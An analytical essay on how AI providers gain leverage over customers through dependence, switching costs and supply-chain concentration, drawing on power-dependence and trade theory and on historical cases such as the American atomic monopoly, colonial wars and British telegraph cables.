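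Emerson thought that unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for a way out. If A is an AI provider and B a customer, four changes can make them more equal:

1. B wants the service less. A law firm that used a model to draft contracts gives the work back to its junior lawyers.
2. B finds other sources. The firm connects a second provider's model, or runs an open-weight model on its own machines.
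3. A wants more from B. Emerson called this giving status, since prestige costs little to give and many people value it highly. A famous hospital could let the provider advertise that its doctors use the model, which the provider would then be sorry to lose.
4. A loses its alternatives to B, because the weaker parties form a coalition. If twenty hospitals negotiate as a single buyer, the provider cannot play one off against another.

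A customer can also make a provider's demand less painful without becoming less dependent. For example, a company that dislikes a ban on some use of the model might change its plans so that the ban no longer matters to it. Emerson called this cost reduction and pointed out that it leaves the weaker side just as exposed to the next demand.

Emerson reported two experiments that support the theory. People conformed more to a group when they wanted more from it, and less when other groups accepted them. The experiments studied small groups, not software contracts, but the same two variables determine what a customer loses when a provider cuts it off: how much it needs the service and what alternatives it has.

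### What a cutoff costs each side

All the figures in this example are invented. A model is worth $10 million a month to a customer after it has paid the bill, and the next best model gives 80% of that value. If the customer has no service for s months while it switches, its loss in the first year, in millions of dollars, is

10s + 2(12 − s)

The first term covers the months with no model, and the second covers the months with the weaker one. If switching takes three months, the customer loses 30 + 18 = $48 million. If it has already connected a second supplier and can switch in a tenth of a month, it loses 1 + 23.8 = $24.8 million. Preparation cuts the loss by about half, but nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the weaker model's lower quality, which preparation cannot remove.

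A customer that is sure the provider will carry out its threat to cut it off should therefore concede up to $48 million in the first case and $24.8 million in the second. If it thinks the chance is only one in four, those limits fall to $12 million and $6.2 million.

The provider also loses money. Suppose it makes a profit of $3 million a month from this customer, or $36 million a year. If its computing capacity would otherwise stand idle, it loses all of that. If other customers are waiting, it may be able to sell 90% of the capacity at the same profit and lose only $3.6 million. Taking these losses as a rough measure of dependence gives the provider's power advantage:

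| Customer's position | Provider's position | Customer's loss | Provider's loss | Provider's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs three months to switch | Capacity stands idle | $48 million | $36 million | $12 million |
| Second supplier connected | Capacity stands idle | $24.8 million | $36 million | −$11.2 million |
| Needs three months to switch | Other buyers waiting | $48 million | $3.6 million | $44.4 million |
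| Second supplier connected | Other buyers waiting | $24.8 million | $3.6 million | $21.2 million |

Cutting off a customer that has refused a demand earns the provider nothing from that customer. The provider gains only if the cutoff frightens other customers into conceding more. Suppose it expects those concessions to be worth $20 million. If the provider has idle capacity, carrying out the threat would cost it $36 million, so a customer who can estimate these figures will expect it to back down. If other buyers are waiting, the cost is only $3.6 million and the threat is believable. However, frightened customers may connect a second supplier instead of conceding anything.

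### Trade and networks as sources of power

Economists studied this kind of leverage between countries long before AI. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Hirschman argued that even when two countries both benefit from trade, the one that would suffer much less from losing it can use that difference to gain political power over the other.

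*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds that this power grows disproportionately as a supplier approaches complete control. A country that buys 95% of an essential input from one source has almost no alternative and must accept that source's terms, but at 85% it can refuse many demands. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if another supplier has even 10% of the market. Russia, for instance, developed its own payment system after 2014, which helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

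Even a fairly small alternative supplier can give an AI customer a lot of security if it has the capacity to serve that customer. A provider with a tenth of the market could take on one large bank, but not all of the market leader's customers at once.

Clayton and colleagues also argue that a dominant state can benefit from credibly limiting its own demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. An AI provider has a similar incentive to promise long notice periods. A related paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimates that countries could get much of the security they want by diversifying only the key inputs that a dominant state controls.

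*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) disputes Hirschman's conclusion. It argues that unequal dependence helps the stronger side get a better price, but that the weaker side will make political concessions only if both sides prefer this to bargaining over money alone.

Suppose a provider could raise a customer's bill by $20 million, and would also like the customer to drop a competitor's product, which would cost the customer $5 million. If the provider values this concession at $8 million, it can ask for the concession and a price rise of $14 million. The provider then gains $22 million instead of $20 million, and the customer loses $19 million instead of $20 million. If the provider values the concession at only $3 million, it does better to raise the bill by the full $20 million.

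The objection is right that a provider already charging as much as a customer will pay can't obtain anything else without giving up revenue. But some providers value other things enough to give up revenue for them, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its limits on military use. The model behind the article also assumes that each side knows what the other wants, while real negotiators often have to guess.

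#### Hubs that can watch and cut off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, extended this work from pairs of countries to networks. Networks that carry money or information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where most others already are. Whoever has authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. They can also cut others off if the hub is a chokepoint, meaning that those others must pass through it. Britain planned to use its communications network, including telegraph cables, to cut others off before the First World War. A government can use a hub in these ways only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and suitable laws and agencies.

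Farrell and Newman compared two networks in which the United States had a strong position. One was SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained the data by subpoena. SWIFT found the demand especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia.

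In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited SWIFT from serving certain Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the talks over its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the European Union could easily have cut the banks off alone. But in 2018 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again after the United States threatened sanctions, despite the European Union's objections.

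American companies also handle a large share of the world's internet traffic, and the US government had legal means to make them hand over information. But it had no comparable means to make them cut other countries off, because it had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control. It also believed that an open internet served American commercial and political interests. The United States could therefore use the internet's hubs for surveillance but not as chokepoints, while it could use SWIFT in both ways.

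An AI provider that runs a model on its own servers can record what its customers send, within the limits of contracts and the law, and can close their accounts. A customer that runs its own copy, as the US Department of War did with Claude Gov, avoids much of this. The US government has jurisdiction over the leading American providers, and its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that it can use export controls to cut off their foreign customers.

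Farrell and Newman's theory excludes markets where many suppliers sell the same commodity and buyers need no shared infrastructure. If AI models became fully interchangeable, the theory would apply less to the companies that make them, but it would still apply to any cloud platform or chip maker that those companies all needed.

### Leverage short of a complete cutoff

A provider can put pressure on a customer without closing its account. In June 2025, Anthropic cut almost all of Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf made a coding tool that competed with Claude Code, and Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage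 of computing power.

Windsurf had some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users, who could still use them with their own access keys. It also temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use that instead.

The Windsurf case shows that Anthropic could hurt a customer at short notice, but it is weaker evidence of leverage because Anthropic did not ask Windsurf for a concession. Anthropic had decided not to supply a company that a competitor seemed about to own. The decision also cost Anthropic less than it would have if Anthropic had had spare computing capacity.

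When compute is scarce, a provider must decide whom to serve first. Anthropic said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. A customer who fears slow service at busy times has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider, even if the provider makes no threat.

Providers also choose who gets a new model first. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf did not have direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, while the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. A few weeks' delay can matter a great deal when users quickly move to the tool with the best model. Early access to Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's chosen partners a similar advantage in cybersecurity.

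Updates give a provider leverage because customers depend on improvements and on keeping the version their software was built for. A provider can delay an improvement, or change or retire an old version before customers are ready. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed GPT-3.5's endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches the model). OpenAI may have had ordinary technical reasons for the change, but customers still had to migrate.

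A provider can forbid particular activities in its conditions of use and enforce some of these bans on every customer at once by training the model to refuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, argues that a small group of companies and countries in this way decides which values most of the world's models follow. It adds that a provider may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, because separate versions cost money and are technically complex. A government with a large market can then influence what people in other countries get from a model. Customers can avoid these restrictions by using a model with different rules, if one of similar quality exists.

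Price is the simplest form of leverage. A provider can charge a customer more if it knows that leaving would be expensive, and it may be able to estimate that expense from how the customer uses the model. A sudden rise in requests, for example, may show that the customer has built a new product around the model. The provider could also use what it learns to launch a competing product, unless its contracts or the law prevent it.

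*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to what an AI system remembers about a person. An assistant that has kept track of someone's plans and preferences for years becomes hard to replace if the person cannot move the record to another provider. The person may have come to rely on the provider's memory of their dealings, while the provider can manage without the person's memory of them.

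### Where supply is concentrated

Hirschman also devised a way to measure concentration, which competition authorities now call the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It squares each supplier's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it. US agencies regard any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected scores for each layer of the AI supply chain.

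| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | About 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
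| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

Model makers are much less concentrated than most of the layers that supply them. The concentration score for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different providers. Its users can already switch providers easily, so the score may understate how dependent other customers are.

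Akimitsu also explains why a supplier of a cheap material can have so much leverage. If an input made up, say, 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by only about 0.1%. But without the input, manufacturers couldn't make the chip. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

A high score shows how few alternatives the buyers have, but not how much the supplier needs them, so it does not prove that the supplier has a power advantage in Emerson's sense. A company with a monopoly on one machine may have only a handful of customers, and losing one could hurt it badly.

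*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) begins to document these relationships. It starts from 36 major model developers and uses a language model to extract links from more than 13,000 public documents, mapping about 9,700 organisations. Many firms are suppliers in one relationship and customers in another, and some investments are circular. The map covers the large developers best and omits private deals, so it is better evidence that a relationship exists than that one doesn't.

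Investment can make both sides more cautious. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing infrastructure. If it cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its investment.

### How hard it is to switch models

People who use a chat assistant can switch easily, and many use several at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.8 platforms in the previous six months. The people surveyed were unusually interested in technology, so the average for the whole population is probably lower.

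Businesses find switching providers harder, because their software has to work with a particular model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that providers use different formats when a model calls an outside tool, so a customer that switches has to adapt its programs. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol reduce this work, but sign-in systems and other features still differ. Moving files and memories stored with one provider also costs money.

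One part of the cost of switching providers is small. A provider can keep a processed copy of a conversation's earlier text and charge much less to reuse it, while a new provider has to process everything from the beginning. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had such a copy with a Qwen model that did not. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the new provider divided the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens and charged about 20 times as much for each as the old provider charged for stored tokens. Together, these differences made the text about 28 times as expensive, although other charges reduced the difference in the total bill.

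Yet the new provider was 44% cheaper than the old one would have been without its stored copy. The customer's only extra expense from switching came from losing that copy. A company that switches once can easily afford this, but an agent that moves between providers many times a day might not be able to. The test covered only one pair of models and the price of processing text. It did not include rewriting software or checking that the new model gives reliable answers, which is likely to cost most businesses far more.

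Spending patterns suggest that many customers do not simply choose the cheapest adequate model. Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, so they earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Brookings attributes their position to lock-in. That is probably part of the explanation, but the revenue figures are also consistent with customers paying more because closed models do better on hard tasks or because they trust the company that runs them.

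### When similar models keep leverage small

If several companies offer models of similar quality and prices keep falling, a provider that makes unwelcome demands should lose its customers. Open-weight models strengthen this argument, because any company with enough computers can offer them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge as long as customers could switch, even if none do.

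New models have sometimes been far cheaper than their competitors. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer in price to its American competitors. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also produced text at less than half their speed.

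Moonshot soon had more demand than it could serve and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A customer planning to move to Moonshot that week would have had to find another host with enough suitable machines.

Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. In the days around the release, shares in Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu AI, fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2%. Taboga suggests that large American companies are better protected because customers also buy other products, computing capacity and trusted contracts from them. These falls fit that explanation but can't establish it, because company earnings and a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also affected prices that week.

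Falling prices do not necessarily make customers less dependent. In the invented example, suppose both models become $1 million a month cheaper. After paying for the model, the customer now gains $11 million a month from the first or $9 million from the second. If switching still takes three months, a cutoff costs the customer $33 million during those months and $18 million over the nine months that follow. The total for the first year is $51 million, $3 million more than before. Lower prices also encourage customers to use a model for more of their work. Competition therefore limits what a provider can charge more reliably than it limits the damage a provider can do by cutting customers off.

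The objection is strongest when a customer has already connected a second model that does the job almost as well. If that model gave 98% of the first one's value and switching took about three days, a cutoff would cost the customer $3.4 million in the first year instead of $48 million. Many firms that use AI for routine writing or customer service could probably reach this position, and even a very large provider would then have little leverage over them.

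A provider still has substantial leverage where its model is much better than the rest, as in some cybersecurity work, or where even a short interruption does serious harm. A hospital that uses a model to read emergency scans cannot wait three days for a replacement. The alternatives must also be independent of each other. Three models from different developers offer little protection if they all run on the same cloud platform, or if one government can order all three developers to stop.

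Both sides may misjudge how long a switch would take. A company that has never run its daily work on its backup model does not know whether switching would take three days or three months, and its provider can only guess.

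## What three earlier technologies gave to those who controlled them

Nobody can yet study an AI lead from beginning to end, but historians have studied leads in other technologies that way. The United States was once the only country with atomic bombs, European armies used industrial weapons to conquer most of Africa, and British companies owned most of the telegraph cables that connected the continents. The first two cases mainly involve coercion, and the third dependence. In each, it helps to ask how exclusive the technology was, what its holder tried to get with it, what the holder got, and what ended the advantage.

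### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. For most of that time, the United States had very few bombs. The stockpile figures below come from Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of how Soviet leaders responded to the monopoly. Battle counts fewer bombers in 1947 than Avey does. The figure for January 1949 comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

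| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) | Aircraft able to deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | Modified B-29 bombers |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | About 30 to 35 B-29s |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | Between 22 and 35 B-29s |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | About 30 to 35 B-29s until mid-year, when newer bombers began to arrive |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | More than 120 aircraft in January |

The Air Force would have struggled to use even these bombs. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled them, and in 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack. Over 303 runs, half the simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

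U.S. planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The United States had 3% of that number in 1947 and 43% in 1949.

#### What the United States tried to obtain

President Harry Truman expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to bring great geopolitical advantages, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Byrnes accepted a more cooperative approach after he realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

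In June 1946 the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up its atomic monopoly. An earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have had a United Nations authority own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, proposed leaving more of this work to private industry. He also demanded swift punishment, which the Soviet Union could not veto, for any country that broke the rules. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much.

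The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed for several independent reasons, including growing mistrust, and that by mid-1946 both governments were using the talks mostly for propaganda.

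#### How the Soviet Union behaved

The nuclear monopoly gained the United States very little in Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place. Between 1945 and 1948, Soviet-backed communists took control of one government after another despite American protests. Stalin was more careful elsewhere. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan but gave up when Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date in March 1946 but left by May. Stalin also dropped his demands for control of the Turkish Straits. The bomb may be one reason for this caution, but the Soviet Union had also just fought an enormously destructive war and had other reasons to avoid a new one.

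In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes to the western sectors of Berlin. It wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state or, failing that, to push them out of the city. The Western powers supplied Berlin by air instead, delivering 2.3 million tons of cargo over fifteen months, according to the Air Force History Support Office's *To Save a City*. The Soviet Union had failed to prevent the new state when it lifted the blockade in May 1949.

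The American nuclear monopoly did not deter the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, but it may have limited the blockade. Soviet forces could have jammed the radars that guided the airlift but did not, and Soviet officials continued to help manage the air routes at a joint safety centre. Food and coal still reached West Berlin from the Soviet zone. The Soviet army in Germany made no preparations for an early attack, although American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

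The United States made one weak attempt to use the bomb as a threat, sending sixty B-29s to Britain in July 1948. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and Soviet leaders probably knew it. Avey argues that the gesture changed little because Soviet leaders already expected atomic attacks in any war with the United States. He admits there is little direct evidence that they considered an American atomic response when they planned the blockade, so he relies on how they behaved and what they said about the bomb more generally. Stalin publicly dismissed atomic bombs as a way to frighten people with weak nerves, but told his scientists to build one because "it will remove the great danger from us".

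The historian David Holloway, whose conclusion Avey supports, thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise, because it did not want to seem weak. In the inequality used earlier for coercion, the monopoly increased h, the harm the Soviet Union could expect from fighting, but also c, the cost of complying. A very visible lead can therefore make a rival both more cautious and less willing to compromise.

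#### Why the United States did not attack first

Several prominent people wanted the United States to fight the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, before the Soviets had a bomb. They included LeMay, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who hoped to prevent a later and much worse nuclear war. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, adds that Quester did not think such a war would have permanently solved the problem of nuclear weapons.

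Quester's explanation fits American policy if the reluctance was about starting a war rather than using the bomb in one. The United States had already destroyed two cities with it, and in September 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons. He said privately that he would use them if necessary. But the size of the stockpile is a simpler explanation for the first three years. With 13 bombs and a far weaker army in Europe, even a ruthless government would have been reckless to attack. By 1949 the arsenal was large enough for the government's scruples to matter more.

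#### Whether nuclear weapons help to compel

Researchers have tested whether nuclear weapons help states get concessions, which is harder than deterring an attack. In their chapter *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state backed a demand with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases.

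After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that threats succeeded 29% of the time with nuclear weapons and 41% without. That gap could be due to chance, so the results do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The researchers argue that the weapons bring no benefit because a nuclear attack might destroy the territory that the challenger wants, and the international reaction would hurt the challenger far more than winning most disputes would help it. For example, Argentina ignored a British demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, although only Britain had nuclear weapons.

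Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later analysis of 52 such pairs, that state was over ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. Kroenig reasons that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to give way first.

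In a separate exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig (2013) objected that some of their results seem to make military weakness an advantage, which he took as a sign of faulty data. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reports that Kroenig's own result disappears under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the statistical model.

The two sides also measure different things. In the crisis data Kroenig used, a state can win by fighting. Many studies therefore count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count the threat before it as a failure because Iraq left Kuwait only when an army drove it out. Both states in each of Kroenig's pairs had nuclear weapons, so his figures cannot measure the advantage of a monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures cover monopolies, but their list of failed threats includes no American threat before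 1964. Neither study is therefore direct evidence about 1945 to 1949.

*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) notes that most cases in both sets of data did not involve a nuclear threat. It finds only ten attempts since 1945 to compel a country by threatening to use nuclear weapons, and three of them plausibly succeeded. A state that expects a nuclear threat can give in before the dispute becomes a crisis. The states that don't give in tend to be determined, so a larger arsenal is a poor guide to who will win. But a target that does not know about the weapon cannot consider it when deciding whether to give in early. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until August 1945, and its surrender that month is one of the three successes.

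A 30% success rate based on only ten cases is very uncertain, but the distinction is still useful. The United States got the most from the atomic bomb when its enemy did not know the bomb existed. Once everyone knew about it, the bomb contributed to Soviet caution but brought few concessions. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, likewise object to treating weapons meant to prevent an attack as tools for winning political concessions.

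#### How the monopoly ended

In September 1944 two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Later forecasts were less accurate. On 24 August 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one five days later. Spies had helped the Soviet project, and the device may have been very similar to the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lobner.

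The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. But it had added more than nine-tenths of its 1949 stockpile after 1947, so its nuclear monopoly ended just as it was becoming militarily useful.

### Industrial weapons in colonial wars

European states wanted territory in Africa and Asia long before they could afford to conquer much of the interior. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that new technology made nineteenth-century conquest cheap. Steamboats carried Europeans up rivers, and quinine protected them from malaria. Fast-firing rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat much larger armies. Railways, steamship lines and telegraph cables then helped the conquerors govern what they had taken.

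European and American factories made nearly all of these weapons, but the technology was much less exclusive than the atomic bomb because many firms and governments were willing to sell it. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms in much of Africa. But they were also competing for influence there, so each had a reason to arm a rival's enemies.

#### Omdurman, 1898

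Britain wanted to control Sudan and keep France away from the upper Nile. On 2 September 1898, outside Omdurman, Herbert Kitchener's army of about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers fought about 50,000 men of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s. The Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight. Artillery, machine guns and modern rifles killed about 11,000 of them, most before they could get close. Kitchener's army lost 48 dead, nearly half of them in a cavalry charge that brought British soldiers within reach of spears and swords.

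The Mahdists had defeated well-armed opponents before, so the advantage of machine guns over spears does not fully explain the result. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles and artillery but little training, and captured many of its weapons. By 1898 they had thousands of rifles, although most were old and the ammunition was poor.

Kitchener could also supply a well-trained army far from the coast. His engineers built a railway across the desert so he did not have to rely on a long and difficult stretch of the Nile. Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle as a young officer, put the cost of the campaign at about £2.35 million in *The River War* (1899). About half of that went on railways.

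Britain got what it wanted. France withdrew from the upper Nile within months, and Britain ruled Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956. British rule ended after the Second World War, when nationalists demanded independence, Britain and Egypt competed for their support, and Britain was giving up other parts of its empire. No new weapon on the Sudanese side forced Britain out.

#### Adwa, 1896

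Two years before Omdurman, Italy tried to turn Ethiopia into a protectorate. It based its claim on a treaty that gave it control of Ethiopian foreign policy in the Italian text but not in the Amharic one. Emperor Menelik II rejected the Italian version. He had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery with money from taxes and exports. France and Russia helped supply him, as did Italy while it still hoped to make him a client.

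On 1 March 1896 an Italian army of about 17,000, including many Eritrean soldiers, advanced on Menelik's forces near Adwa. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with firearms. The Italian brigades lost contact with one another on unfamiliar ground during the night, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. At least 6,000 of the Italian army's soldiers died and about 3,000 were taken prisoner. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead range from about 4,000 to 7,000. That October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept its colony in Eritrea.

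Italy had better-trained artillery crews and a much larger industrial economy, but its lead in weapons was small, and Menelik had far more soldiers. His position also fits Emerson's theory of dependence. Several countries were willing to sell him weapons, so Italy could not disarm him by refusing to sell him its own.

Menelik's purchases did not protect Ethiopia for ever. In 1935 Italy invaded again, using aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. Ethiopia could not build an air force to match Italy's, although it had bought enough rifles to match an Italian army in 1896.

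#### Who can adopt a new weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country benefits from a military innovation depends on what the innovation costs and how well the country's armed forces can adapt. The cost reflects the price of the equipment and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Armed forces tend to adapt better if they experiment and do not define their purpose too narrowly. An innovation that is expensive but fits existing armed forces mostly helps countries that are already rich. One that requires armed forces to reorganise gives newcomers a chance to overtake established powers. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the United States and Japan became much better at fighting with them.

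Horowitz studied navies, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, not colonial wars, but the same two conditions help explain Omdurman and Adwa. Menelik could afford rifles and already had a system for assembling an army from many provinces. The Mahdists had rifles too, but they lacked a reliable supply of ammunition and attacked in a way that suited their opponent. Rifles were easier to acquire than the supplies, organization and tactics that made them effective, and few African states could have paid for a railway like Kitchener's.

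### British telegraph cables

By the late nineteenth century, governments, banks and newspapers all depended on undersea telegraph cables. Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991) puts the share of the world's cable length held by Britain and its empire at about two-thirds in 1892 and 56% in 1908. Private firms owned most of the British network, above all the Eastern Telegraph Company and its associates. British firms also owned most of the ships that could lay and repair cables, and British merchants dominated the trade in gutta-percha, the tree gum used to insulate the cables.

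Other countries could build cables, but a new network was expensive and less useful than one that already went everywhere, as Reddy points out in a comparison of the cables with AI. The British government also wanted a route that touched only British territory, called the All-Red Line. Its last section, across the Pacific, opened in 1902. Governments in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand paid for it because private companies did not expect it to be profitable.

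#### What the companies controlled and what the state controlled

In peacetime the companies decided where to lay cables, how much to charge and whose faults to repair first. They mainly wanted profits, and they had no authority to censor messages for reasons of state or to attack a foreign competitor's cable.

Companies owned the telegraph cables, but the British state decided who could land a cable on British territory, and only the state could order censorship. Its licences could give official messages priority and let the government take over a line in an emergency. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, British officials censored telegrams on the companies' routes to southern Africa, including those sent by foreigners. This annoyed other governments, and France and Germany put more effort into building their own cables.

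The state could also act without the companies. Early on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, a British Post Office ship cut five German cables in the English Channel. No British company controlled those cables, but Britain could cut them because it had a prepared plan, a suitable ship and control of the sea around them.

#### What Britain gained

Germany could still communicate abroad, but only by radio, which anyone could overhear, or over other countries' lines. This gave British codebreakers much more German traffic to work with.

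In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. He offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. His telegram reached Washington over an American diplomatic line, which President Woodrow Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. That line ran through Britain, where codebreakers copied the message and read part of it. Britain did not want to reveal that it was intercepting American diplomatic traffic, so its agents obtained another copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. That copy was in an older code, which the British had largely solved.

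Britain gave the text to the American government in February, and newspapers published it on 1 March. The United States declared war on 6 April. The telegram helped turn American opinion against Germany, but German submarines had also resumed attacking neutral ships in February, so nobody can say how much difference the telegram made by itself. British access to the cables would have been far less useful without people who could break the codes.

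Britain got the telegram without threatening to cut anyone off. It gained information about Germany and then gave the United States a reason to do what Britain wanted. This kind of influence is harder to resist than a threat because the target may not know about it, but it depends on secrecy. Germany would have changed its codes if it had learned that Britain could read the message.

#### How Britain lost the advantage

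Rival cables gradually reduced Britain's share to about half by 1923. But an alternative route helps in a conflict only if the opponent cannot reach it, and Britain could still cut the cable Germany had opened to New York via the Azores in 1900.

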